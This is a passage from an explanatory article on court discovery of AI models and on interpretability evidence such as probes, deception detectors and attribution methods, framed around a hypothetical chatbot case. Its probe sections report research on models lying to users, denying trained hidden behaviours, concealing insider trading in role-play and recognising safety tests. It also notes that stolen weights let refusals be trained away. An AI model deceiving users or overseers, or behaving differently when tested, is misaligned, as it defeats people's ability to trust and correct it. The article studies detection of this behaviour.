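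Accusations of destroying evidence have already arisen in AI litigation, though they concerned messages rather than models. In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) asked a federal court in Texas to find that Elon Musk's xAI had destroyed relevant communications. OpenAI alleged that xAI had told employees to use tools that automatically delete messages, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk’s xAI of Destroying Evidence in Court Fight* (2026).

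### Relevance and proportionality

Saving a model costs little, but the other side can obtain it only if it falls within Rule 26(b)(1), which covers nonprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and "proportional to the needs of the case". The judge weighs the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the material would help resolve the dispute, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit.

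xAI and its sister company X Corp. failed on both relevance and proportionality in the same Texas case. They had sued Apple and OpenAI over the deal that put ChatGPT into the iPhone's operating system, and they wanted OpenAI's source code to show that Apple could have integrated their own chatbot, Grok, as well. In January 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas (2026) refused. Magistrate Judge Hal Ray could not see how the code bore on whether Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok. OpenAI had already produced technical documents on the relevant interfaces and had offered to drop any argument about feasibility that depended on the code. Judge Ray added that before he would order any party to produce such sensitive material, the other side would have to show that it had first tried to get what it needed without it.

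Courts in the copyright cases against OpenAI have ordered the company to disclose much more. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, the plaintiffs asked for a complete dataset used to train GPT-4, but OpenAI offered only the documents of at least 20,000 words. In January 2025 the judge ordered OpenAI to produce the whole dataset under a security protocol, according to *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise. The firm also notes that in the *New York Times* case the court allowed the plaintiffs to inspect ChatGPT's source code in a secure room cut off from the internet.

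OpenAI called the material proprietary each time, so secrecy alone does not explain the difference. The training data in *Tremblay* was where the alleged copying took place, while the source code in *X Corp.* was at most indirect evidence about a business deal. The blood-thinner case is closer to *Tremblay* because the family says the model itself is defective, but the family should still expect a judge to ask what it tried first. A sensible order would be to test the public chatbot, then request the company's internal evaluations, then token probabilities and access to checkpoints, and finally interventions, but only for a question the earlier steps leave open.

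The company can also argue that interpretability methods are too unreliable for the weights to help resolve anything, so the likely benefit is small. This argument did not arise in *X Corp.* The expert could respond by showing that her method detects a tendency to agree that was planted in an open model of similar design. This test would also help prepare for the Rule 702 hearing.

#### Orders about logs

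If thousands of other patients received similar advice, logs would help to show that the model was disposed to give it. The longest dispute over logs began in the *New York Times* litigation, where Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused in January 2025 to make OpenAI keep all its output logs. In May, Wang (2025) ordered it to preserve everything it would otherwise have deleted, including chats users had asked it to delete, because OpenAI had still not said whether it would keep that data without an order. The district judge left the order in place in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). In October, the news publishers and OpenAI agreed to end the continuing duty to preserve data, with some conditions, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under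 the Preservation Order* (2025).

The dispute then moved from keeping logs to producing them. On 5 January 2026 the court upheld orders for a sample of 20 million de-identified chats, Data Privacy and Security Insider reports. Later that month a magistrate judge rejected most of a batch of the plaintiffs' requests for wider discovery, according to *Judge Mostly Rejects Discovery Requests In OpenAI MDL* (Weld, 2026). The Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by an AI model, describes a further order in March for sets of 78 million and 10 million logs. A lawyer should confirm that order on the docket before citing it.

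#### An order that mentions weights

Web searches found one discovery order that mentions model weights. Disney and other studios sued the image generator Midjourney for copyright infringement, and Midjourney then asked for evidence of the studios' own work with AI. In June 2026 the court ordered the studios to produce documents sufficient to show their development of consumer image and video generators featuring the disputed characters, "including training datasets, datasources, or model weights". The order therefore covers documents about weights and may not require the studios to hand over a working model. *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026), a post on the law professor Rebecca Tushnet's blog, quotes and criticises the ruling.

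The same ruling protects a plaintiff's early testing. Midjourney wanted every prompt the studios had tried before suing, including those that produced nothing useful. The court refused because the choice of prompts revealed the lawyers' thinking. Tushnet objects that this makes it harder to find out how hard the infringing images were to produce. The family's lawyers could rely on the ruling for prompts they tried themselves, but their expert should not. A witness retained to testify must disclose the facts and data she considered in forming her opinions, so she should log every prompt, including those to which the chatbot gave good advice.

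### DNA software and the circular burden

American courts had a similar argument about secret software before chatbots existed. The program TrueAllele estimates how likely a DNA sample is to have come from a particular person. Two criminal defendants asked for its source code, and courts ruled in opposite ways. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, by Cen, Ismael and Zheng, compares the decisions.

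In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court refused access, reasoning that the defence already understood the method from patents and articles and could assess the program's reliability from published validation studies. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court granted access. The program's developer, Dr. Perlin, had written six of the seven validation studies, and the court saw that using his evidence to block the independent review that might rebut it would be circular. The defence also pointed to another DNA program, FST, built on the same general method. An audit of FST's code had revealed a choice to leave out weakly informative parts of the DNA, which nobody could have learned from descriptions of the method. Researchers later showed that this choice overstated the likelihood of guilt.

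*Pickett* is the better guide for language models. Programmers at least wrote TrueAllele to follow a published method, whereas Cen and her co-authors point out that nearly identical procedures can produce different AI systems. The company's published safety reports would be comparable to Dr. Perlin's studies. But the men in both DNA cases faced criminal punishment, and a judge may be less willing to order a company to open its software to a family seeking damages.

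The two cases also illustrate what Cen and colleagues call a catch-22. A plaintiff must explain why she needs access, but often can't do so without it. They trace the problem to seven things that developers have and challengers usually lack: the model, data, documentation, logs from actual use, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. The last three get less attention, but a plaintiff who obtains the weights can do very little with them if she has no way to run them.

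Judges can order disclosure even when the party requesting it cannot yet prove what the material contains. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors wanted the datasets Meta had used to fine-tune its Llama models, but could not prove that the datasets contained their books because they had never seen the data. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said that plaintiffs need not prove their case to get discovery and need only show that the search is worthwhile. It ordered Meta to produce the fine-tuning data but not the much larger raw data.

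#### Exchanging one form of access for another

The article's most practical idea is that one kind of access can often substitute for another. If a developer will not release its model, good documentation and enough computing power for systematic tests may partly make up for it. A developer could therefore protect what it considers most sensitive, as long as the plaintiff can still test her claim. In the before-and-after comparison, for example, chatting with two checkpoints could replace a search through the training data. But no quantity of logs can replace an intervention if the dispute is over whether the model *used* a piece of information.

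Cen and her co-authors turn this into a test with three steps. The court first asks whether the plaintiff cannot prove her claim now but could with the developer's level of access. It then compares the requested access with the minimum needed to reproduce the basis of the claim. The request passes if

$$\frac{B_{\text{requested}}}{R_{\text{requested}}} \geq \frac{B_{\text{minimum}}}{R_{\text{minimum}}}$$

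where $B$ is what the plaintiff would have to spend to create equivalent access herself and $R$ is the financial risk to the developer. In the third step, the developer may offer an alternative that serves the same purpose without lowering the ratio.

The formula is less objective than it looks. Suppose the minimum is supervised testing, which would cost the family $200,000 to recreate and puts $50,000 of the company's money at risk. The ratio is 4. The weights would cost $100 million to recreate, and a leak would cost the company $20 billion. If the chance of a leak is 1%, the risk is $200 million, the ratio is 0.5 and the request fails. If the chance is 0.1%, the ratio is 5 and the request passes. No judge can tell whether the chance is 1% or 0.1%. $B$ is also an odd measure of benefit, because it depends on what a model costs to build, not on how much it would help prove the case. The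 first and third steps would be more useful in a real hearing.

### Protective orders and who may look

A judge who orders production can limit who sees the material through a protective order, which sorts documents into tiers. The *Modified Stipulated Protective Order in Books cases* (2025), from copyright litigation, has tiers for confidential material, material for the lawyers' eyes only, and source code. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California offers a model protective order for patent cases with the same tiers, though the source code tier is optional. The searches found no protective order with a tier for model weights, so parties will probably borrow the terms for source code until one appears.

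Inspection terms written for source code fit model weights badly. A reviewer can read code on a single offline computer, and Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) describes the same arrangement for plaintiffs in San Francisco inspecting OpenAI's training data. But an expert learns little from reading weights, so she has to run the model. Just loading a trillion-weight model would fill the memory of ten processors with 200 gigabytes each. She also needs to save large files of activations and bring her own software, both of which those terms may forbid.

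Developers have a real security concern about handing over a model's weights. A thief with the weights can run the model without the company's filters and train away its refusals, and the company cannot take the copy back. A protective order lets a judge punish whoever leaks the weights, but it does not undo the leak. The concern is much weaker when the company has already published the weights. The expert can then download them herself and needs only the deployment details from the company.

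The company may also object to the particular expert. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, artists suing image-generator companies wanted to show confidential material to Dr. Zhao, an academic who had released tools meant to disrupt image-generating models. The parties' protective order required the companies to prove that the risk of harm outweighed the artists' need to show him the material (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order re Dr. Zhao in Andersen v. Stability AI*, 2025). The magistrate judge found that they had done so, and Orrick (2025) upheld her ruling in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd*. Dr. Zhao could still testify, but he could not see anything properly marked highly confidential.

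That ruling should worry anyone who hires an interpretability expert, because many people with the right skills have worked for a competing AI company, work for one now, or hope to. Others publish methods for getting around a model's safeguards. The family should settle whether its expert will be allowed to see the material before paying her to design an analysis around it.

### Hosted analysis and neutral experts

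With hosted analysis, the weights stay on the company's machines. The expert sends in her code and gets back probabilities, activations or the results of an intervention. This addresses most of the security concern and gives the expert processors she lacks. For a large commercial model, hosted analysis is probably the only form of deep access a judge would order today.

In the *New York Times* case, OpenAI gave the news publishers two virtual machines for searching its training data. According to Cen and her co-authors, the publishers had spent more than 150 hours on the work when their programs and results on one machine were deleted. The *Times* blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed the way the publishers had used the system. The publishers then served what OpenAI counted as nearly 500 million formal requests. The two sides eventually agreed that OpenAI would search for the publishers'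 web addresses and for six-word sequences from their articles, which can miss paraphrased text.

A better order for the family would require automatic backups and forbid the company's lawyers from looking at the expert's queries. It would also let her check that she is working on the right model. If the company logged the token probabilities of the man's reply, she can recompute them and compare. If it didn't log them, it should at least state the model's hash under oath. She also needs permission to change activations as well as read them, because read-only access would limit her to probes. The safest arrangement is to have the machines run by a third party that both sides trust.

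Under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge can appoint an expert whom either side may question. In a civil case, the parties share the expert's fees as the judge directs. A neutral expert reduces the number of people who handle the weights and avoids most objections like the one to Dr. Zhao. But in a field where two competent teams can explain the same model in inconsistent ways, the choice of expert may determine the answer, and jurors may trust a witness because the judge picked her. It would be wiser to appoint a neutral expert to run the analyses that each side's expert specifies, and to leave the interpretation to the parties' experts, whom the lawyers can cross-examine.

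### Disclosure and logging in the European Union

Most European countries have no pre-trial discovery on the American scale, so the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes a large difference. It treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules, although an update that substantially modifies a product can bring it under the new ones. Member states must have their own laws in force by the same date. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so a claimant has to check the law of the country where she sues.

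Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. Plausibility is a lower standard than the one in *X Corp.* and should ease the catch-22. However, the directive does not specify whether "evidence" includes a chance to run the model.

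Article 10 provides the main incentive. If the defendant fails to disclose what the court ordered, the court presumes that the product was defective. To get a comparable presumption about lost evidence, a US plaintiff must prove that the other side meant to deprive her of it. Even after full disclosure, a European court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what she alleges is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, and this could reverse the usual roles. The company would offer an interpretability expert to show that the model's tendency did not produce the advice, and the claimant would attack the expert's method.

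The EU's AI Act will help less, and later. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs, and Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep them for at least six months. ComplexDiscovery reports that an amending regulation that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A general chatbot may fall outside both groups even when a patient asks it about his medicine. If it does, the record for a model like the one in the blood-thinner case will depend on what the company chose to log and how quickly the family's lawyers wrote to the company.

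## Reading information from activations with probes

Once the family's expert can run the company's model on the man's conversation, she can record the model's activations and find out what information they contain. The family wants her to say that the model represented the danger he was in and endorsed stopping anyway. A probe can help with the first half of that claim. It takes little compute to train and is fairly easy to explain to a jury, but its results are easy to overstate.

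### Building a probe for medical risk

The expert first needs a definition that two people would apply the same way. "At medical risk" is too vague, so she might use "the user wants to stop a prescribed medicine that is dangerous to stop without a doctor's advice". She then collects and labels 2,500 conversations, half with this property and half without, and sets 500 aside for the final test.

Next, she runs the other 2,000 through the company's model and records the activations at one layer, at the last token before the reply begins. If she recorded them during the reply, the probe could score well just by recognising that the model was writing a warning. Each recording is a list of several thousand numbers, $a_1$ to $a_n$. The probe multiplies each number by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

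$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + \dots + w_n a_n)}}$$

Software adjusts the coefficients $w_1$ to $w_n$ and the constant $b$ until $p$ is as close as possible to 1 for the conversations with the property and to 0 for the rest. For example, suppose a probe uses only two activations, with coefficients of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. If the activations are 1.5 and 0.5, the total is $2 \times 1.5 - 1 \times 0.5 - 1 = 1.5$, and $p$ is about 82%. Fitting the probe's coefficients does not change the model's weights.

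Researchers read activations from different layers and tokens. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, used layer 15 of a small Llama model and averaged the activations over the whole reply. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) used layer 22 of the much larger Llama 3.3 70B to reproduce an earlier probe. The expert may try several layers, but she must pick one before she looks at the 500 test conversations, so that she doesn't pick the one that happened to do best on them.

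To turn $p$ into a yes or no, she sets a threshold, often the one at which the probe wrongly flags 1% of conversations without the property. Researchers also report AUROC, which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a probe with an AUROC below 0.5 tends to rank negative examples above positive ones. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so a probe can have a good AUROC and still give poor yes-or-no answers.

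Her error rate also has a weakness that more data won't fix. The labels describe the user, and nobody has an independent record of what the model represented, which is what the claim is about. If the model didn't represent the danger in a test conversation and the probe indicated no risk, she would count that as a probe error, even though the probe may have read the activations correctly.

### Why a readable property may have no effect

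Suppose the probe gets 98% of the test conversations right and gives the man's conversation a $p$ of 0.97. The expert can say that, just before the reply, the activations held information from which her classifier could identify him as at risk. As with the man's age, this does not show that the information affected the reply, because the model's later layers may not use the combination of numbers that the probe found. The expert would need an intervention to show that they do.

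Yoo and Skapars cite Hewitt and Liang's argument that a probe's high accuracy alone is weak evidence that a model represents a property, because the probe may have learned the task itself or picked up surface cues. The man typed the name of his medicine, so a probe with thousands of coefficients might simply learn a list of dangerous drugs.

Hewitt and Liang's remedy is a control task. The expert gives each drug a meaningless label by tossing a coin, so that every conversation about warfarin might count as "heads" and every one about ibuprofen as "tails". She then trains a second probe of the same kind to predict these labels. If the original probe gets 95% on the real property and the control probe gets 92% on the coin tosses, most of the original probe's success could come from memorising drug names. If the control probe gets only 55%, memorisation is a poor explanation. She should also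 test the original probe on drugs that never appeared in training, and compare it with a classifier that sees only the text. If that classifier does as well, the company will question whether the jury needs to hear about activations.

### Labels that mean two things at once

A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of training examples, which may not be the concept the expert meant to detect. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a translation model and training data in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to these people could represent "doctor" or "male", and no example from that data can show which.

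If the family's at-risk conversations all concern prescription drugs and the others concern vitamins, the probe may detect prescription drugs rather than risk. Better examples would be pairs of conversations that mention the same drug in nearly the same words. In one, the patient's cardiologist has told him to stop taking it before surgery, and in the other he has decided to stop on his own.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, showed how much this can matter. They had three open models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as a character such as a flat-earther, and used the answers to test eight earlier probes for truth and lies. Most of the probes did well at first, but every false answer had followed an instruction to play a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. The researchers then placed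 the true and false answers after the same instruction. On Llama 3.3 70B, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and another's from 0.901 to 0.328, both worse than guessing.

Part of the explanation was that the earlier probes responded to whether an answer followed instructions. In one test, the model had to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. All but one of the earlier probes tended to score the wrong answers that followed the instruction as more truthful. The probe with the most training data, nearly 130,000 responses, still scored only 0.032. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained their own probe on examples that included instructions to answer falsely, and it scored 0.976 on the shared-instruction test. They expect that other confounders remain.

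*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports two probes that were both perfect on held-out examples of the original kind but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same new trials. This should worry a judge even more, because opposing experts using such probes could each truthfully report a perfect test result and then give opposite readings of the man's conversation.

### Probes for deception

The family may also want to claim that the model deceived him. The best-known probe for this comes from a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues, *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They trained a logistic probe on Llama 3.3 70B's activations to distinguish true statements that followed an instruction to be honest from the same statements after an instruction to be dishonest. They then tested it on quite different situations, including one in which the model plays a trading bot that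 has acted on an inside tip and has to report to its boss. *The Truth Was Never Gone* gives the study's AUROC as 0.96 to 0.999.

They also reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies with 1% false positives. When researchers at the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt the probe, they could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) explains that the code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, while the original paper described using the average score for each reply. With the threshold corrected, detection on the role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%. A lawyer could not have found this discrepancy by reading the published article, which is a good reason to demand an expert's code as well as her report.

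#### Doubts about the labels

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They argue that nobody has enough examples that can confidently be labelled as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief in order to achieve something. Chughtai also co-wrote the Goldowsky-Dill study. A false answer may be a trained reflex, like an opossum playing dead, or the model may be playing a part. When Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario about a secret agent who must lie to the President, it wrote its reply like a scene from a novel, with details such as ramrod posture.

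Prompts can also change what a model treats as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. They think Gemini's claim to be Qwen may be better described as honest than as deceptive. They accept that detectors trained on simple cases might work on strategic deception, but object that nobody can yet test this.

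They also leave out flattery and excessive validation of users, because developers can measure those from behaviour. The family alleges something close to these behaviours. A model that agrees too readily can give dangerous advice without intending to deceive, so a deception probe may be the wrong tool for this case even if it works.

One way around the problem is to look for lies and ignore intent. Liars' Bench, a 2025 test set by Kretschmar and colleagues, counts a reply as a lie if the model says something it believes to be false. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes one of its settings, in which a model lies to a user who has stated a harmful aim by choosing a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. Cooney and colleagues say that in the benchmark's tests, detection methods, including probes of the Goldowsky-Dill type, had near-chance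 accuracy in many settings. But they also had a model review the labels in the harmful-aim setting, and it disagreed with 34% of those marked as lies for Llama 3.3 70B, so wrong labels may explain some of the failures.

#### Lies from prompts and lies from training

Cooney and colleagues tried to build a better test. They first prompted 31 open models to lie about facts the models knew, and found detection tended to work better on more capable models. They then trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. Some assumed the user was a woman but said they had no information about the user's gender. The researchers kept only the examples in which the model's written reasoning revealed the belief it was denying.

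On these trained lies, the Goldowsky-Dill type of probe fell from a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 to 0.52. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest replies correctly cleared, so 0.5 is chance. The probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so its scores still carried some information about lying, but a threshold set on ordinary replies no longer worked for these models. The institute's own probe, which reads the activations when the model answers "did you lie?", fell from a balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.65. A separate model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the selection of examples favoured it. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, though they may help in a broader audit.

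Other results from 2026 are more encouraging. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe built on Qwen detected deception in two other model families, and that the signal carried over between languages. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) could reconcile this with the failures. It proposes that a model holds several representations of truth, some general and some specific to one subject, and that a probe trained on narrow data may learn a narrow one.

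Yoo and Skapars found a similar result when they trained a probe on role-play and tested it on three other kinds of deception, where its AUROC was 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. Probes trained directly on the new data scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the activations contained the information, but the first probe had learned the wrong way to extract it. An expert who uses a deception probe should therefore train it on varied examples and test it on conversations like the disputed one. Further training of a model can also make an internal detector misleading, even if it worked well on an earlier version.

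### Tools that describe activations in words

A probe measures only the property its builder chose. Two newer tools give their output in ordinary sentences. The first, the activation oracle, is a copy of the model that researchers train to take activations as input and answer questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained its oracles on about a million examples. An expert could give an oracle the activations from the man's conversation and ask whether the user is in danger.

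The oracle's reply would sound confident whatever its quality. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that the answers come with no indication of certainty, and cites a test in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. Correct answers can also mislead. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that. The jury would then learn little more than it could from the transcript. An oracle's failure to mention something also doesn't prove that the model missed it, because fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, according to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026).

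The second tool is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in May 2026. It consists of two models. One turns an activation into a short description, and the other sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate rebuild, which the researchers measure as

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the rebuilt activation}}{\text{error of always guessing the average activation}}$$

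The autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect. But Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that this objective does not require a description to be true or even readable.

The researchers tested the descriptions' accuracy by checking them against the text the model had been reading. False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat during training. Broad themes were right more often than details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a royal chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers advise looking for repeated themes. They use the tool to generate hypotheses, which they then test by other means.

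These checks cover only claims about the text. There is no comparable way to check a description of what the model was "thinking". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find that descriptions were more likely to mention being tested when they came from safety tests than from real use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that some internal state tracks that difference, but argues that identifying the state does not explain it.

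One of Anthropic's examples shows how a jury could misread descriptions of a model's activations. The researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions of Claude's activations referred to deception, but only at the token where Claude gave the answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. A plaintiff's lawyer could present the same descriptions as an admission of intent to deceive.

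Later work has made the descriptions more accurate without removing the main difficulty. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found a training method that slows the growth of invented claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) also reduced false claims, by rewarding statements that a second model could verify. In a test closer to a legal question, they gave a small Qwen model multiple-choice questions with a misleading mark beside a wrong answer, and checked whether the descriptions could show that the mark had caused a mistake. They knew whether it had because they had rerun each question without the mark.

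Their improvements did not help on this test. They cite a 2026 study as a possible reason. In that study, several activation tools, including these autoencoders, did no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The company says the man's own prompts produced the advice, which implies that different prompts would have changed it. For now, editing his messages and running the model again would give better evidence on this than activation tools.

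### What a positive result is worth

Suppose a deception probe catches 95% of deceptive outputs and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. The family's expert runs it on 100,000 logged replies, of which one in a thousand, or 100, are deceptive. The probe flags 95 of those, and also 999 of the 99,900 honest replies. Only 95 of its 1,094 flags are right, or about 8.7%. In general, if $d$ is the detection rate, $f$ the false positive rate and $r$ the share of outputs that are deceptive,

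$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{d\,r}{d\,r + f\,(1-r)}$$

If half of all replies are deceptive, about 99% of the replies that the same probe flags are deceptive. An expert who says "the false positive rate is 1%, so I am 99% sure" has confused the chance that an honest reply is flagged with the chance that a flagged reply is honest.

Nobody knows how often a commercial chatbot deceives its users, and an interpretability expert has no special ability to guess. She should therefore report a likelihood ratio, $d/f$, which here is 95, meaning that a flag is 95 times as common among deceptive outputs as among honest ones. A juror would start with the odds of deception based on the other evidence and multiply them by 95. Starting odds of 1 to 999 become 95 to 999, which is the same 8.7%. This way the expert testifies only to what she measured and leaves the starting odds to the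 jury.

The ratio depends a lot on where she measured the detection and false positive rates. With the corrected detection rate of 73.2% on role-play and a false positive rate of 1%, it is about 73. For a probe with a balanced accuracy of 0.52, as on the trained lies, a false positive rate of 1% would mean a detection rate of only 5%, and a ratio of 5. If the false positive rate has risen to 40%, the ratio is 1.1 and a flag is almost no evidence. Since the same balanced accuracy is compatible with both ratios, an expert who reports only balanced accuracy has not given the jury the ratio it needs.

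Cooney and colleagues set their thresholds on a standard collection of everyday requests. A false positive rate measured on those requests may not hold for anxious patients asking about medicines. A US court considering lie detection by brain scan faced a similar problem, because results from laboratory lies did not carry over easily to real ones. The expert should state the model version, the kind of conversation and the number of examples behind each rate. If she tested 300 honest medical conversations and got no false positives, the true rate could still be about 1%.

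The same calculation applies when the company's expert reports that the probe found nothing. If the probe detects 95% of deception with a 1% false positive rate, a negative result cuts the odds of deception to about a twentieth of what they were. If it detects only 5%, a negative result cuts the odds by only 4%, and the company would be wrong to present that as evidence that its chatbot was honest.

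## Attributing an output to parts of the input or to training data

The family blames the company's training for the advice, and the company blames the man's prompts. Attribution looks made for this dispute, because it can divide responsibility for an output among parts of the conversation or among the training examples. (Attribution graphs, despite the name, trace an output through a model's internal components and belong with circuits.)

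### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. To apply it to a prompt, the expert measures how often the model endorses stopping with every possible combination of passages present. She then imagines adding the passages one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each passage with the average change it makes on arrival. If there are $n$ passages in the set $N$, and $v(S)$ is the probability when only the passages in $S$ are present, the share of passage $i$ is

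$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Suppose an input can include two passages, "I feel fine" and "I want to stop taking it". The model endorses stopping 10% of the time with neither passage or only one, and 70% of the time with both. In either order, the passage added first has no effect and the one added second raises the rate by 60 points. Averaged over the two orders, each passage is credited with 30 points.

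These figures assume that the expert deletes passages. She might instead replace "I want to stop taking it" with "Should I stop taking it?" because she thinks the fair comparison is with a patient who asks. Suppose the model endorses stopping 40% of the time when a man who feels fine asks this, and 10% when he asks without saying how he feels. Now "I feel fine" gets $\frac{1}{2}(30 + 60) = 45$ points and his stated wish gets $\frac{1}{2}(0 + 30) = 15$. The share for his wish has halved, though the model and the conversation are the same. The expert has to choose the baseline, which is what she compares the real prompt with, because the formula does not specify it. The company's expert would probably prefer deletion, since it gives the man's wish a larger share.

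Different causal facts can also produce the same shares. If the probability of endorsement had been 10% with neither passage and 70% with one or both, each passage would still get 30 points. Removing one passage would then prevent none of the endorsements, whereas in the original example it would have prevented most of them. Because the but-for test can give different results for identical shares, an expert should report the four probabilities as well as the shares.

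Shapley shares always add up to the whole difference between the full prompt and the baseline, and the method holds the model's weights fixed, so it cannot assign any share to the training. If the company's expert testified that the man's words account for the whole increase from 10% to 70%, the testimony would therefore be true but nearly useless. Testing whether the training mattered requires changing the model.

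### Integrated gradients

With 20 passages there are more than a million combinations, so experts usually estimate Shapley values from a sample. SHAP is the best-known tool for this. Integrated gradients is often cheaper, but it requires access to the model's internals. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when one input number changes slightly. The expert moves from the baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$ in small steps and adds up the gradients of the output $F$ along the way:

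$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For text, the $x_i$ are the numbers the model looks up for each token, and a token's score is the sum over its numbers. In a toy version of the first example, let the probability in percent be $10 + 60x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ run from 0 (passage absent) to 1 (present). If both start at 0, each passage gets $60\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = 30$ points. If $x_1$ still starts at 0 but $x_2$ starts at one half, the first passage gets 45 points and the second gets 15, so the choice of baseline matters just as much here.

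A further problem with real models is that a point halfway between "stop" and a blank is not a word, and the model was never trained on such points. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The scores must predict the effect of actually changing the input, and the changes must be of a kind that the model's training covered. According to the paper, gradient methods fail the first condition and methods that remove parts of the input fail the second. A developer can fix the second failure by training a model on inputs with parts masked, but this doesn't help with a chatbot already trained in the ordinary way. Deleting whole sentences partly solves the problem, because the remaining text still reads like a normal conversation.

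### Three older criticisms, and what has happened since

An attribution may reflect the input and hardly depend on the model. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), using image classifiers and methods that highlight the pixels behind a decision. In one test they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and in the other they trained a model on shuffled labels. Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, still produced much the same highlights, while plain gradients passed the tests. Integrated gradients could still show the object's outline after randomisation, partly because the formula multiplies by the input.

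Different attribution methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same output. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues ran six methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets, including news articles and criminal defendants' records. The methods often differed on which inputs mattered most, and even on whether an input pushed the output up or down. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had encountered such conflicts at work, and many resolved them by personal preference.

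Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). Their theorem covers methods that are complete, meaning the shares add up to the total change, and linear, meaning the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. Shapley values and integrated gradients meet both conditions. For models as flexible as neural networks, using such scores to predict how the output would respond to a change in an input can be no better than guessing. The two examples with equal shares show this difficulty on a small scale. The theorem does not imply that the scores always fail, and the researchers recommend the simple alternative of defining the question precisely and running the model repeatedly to answer it.

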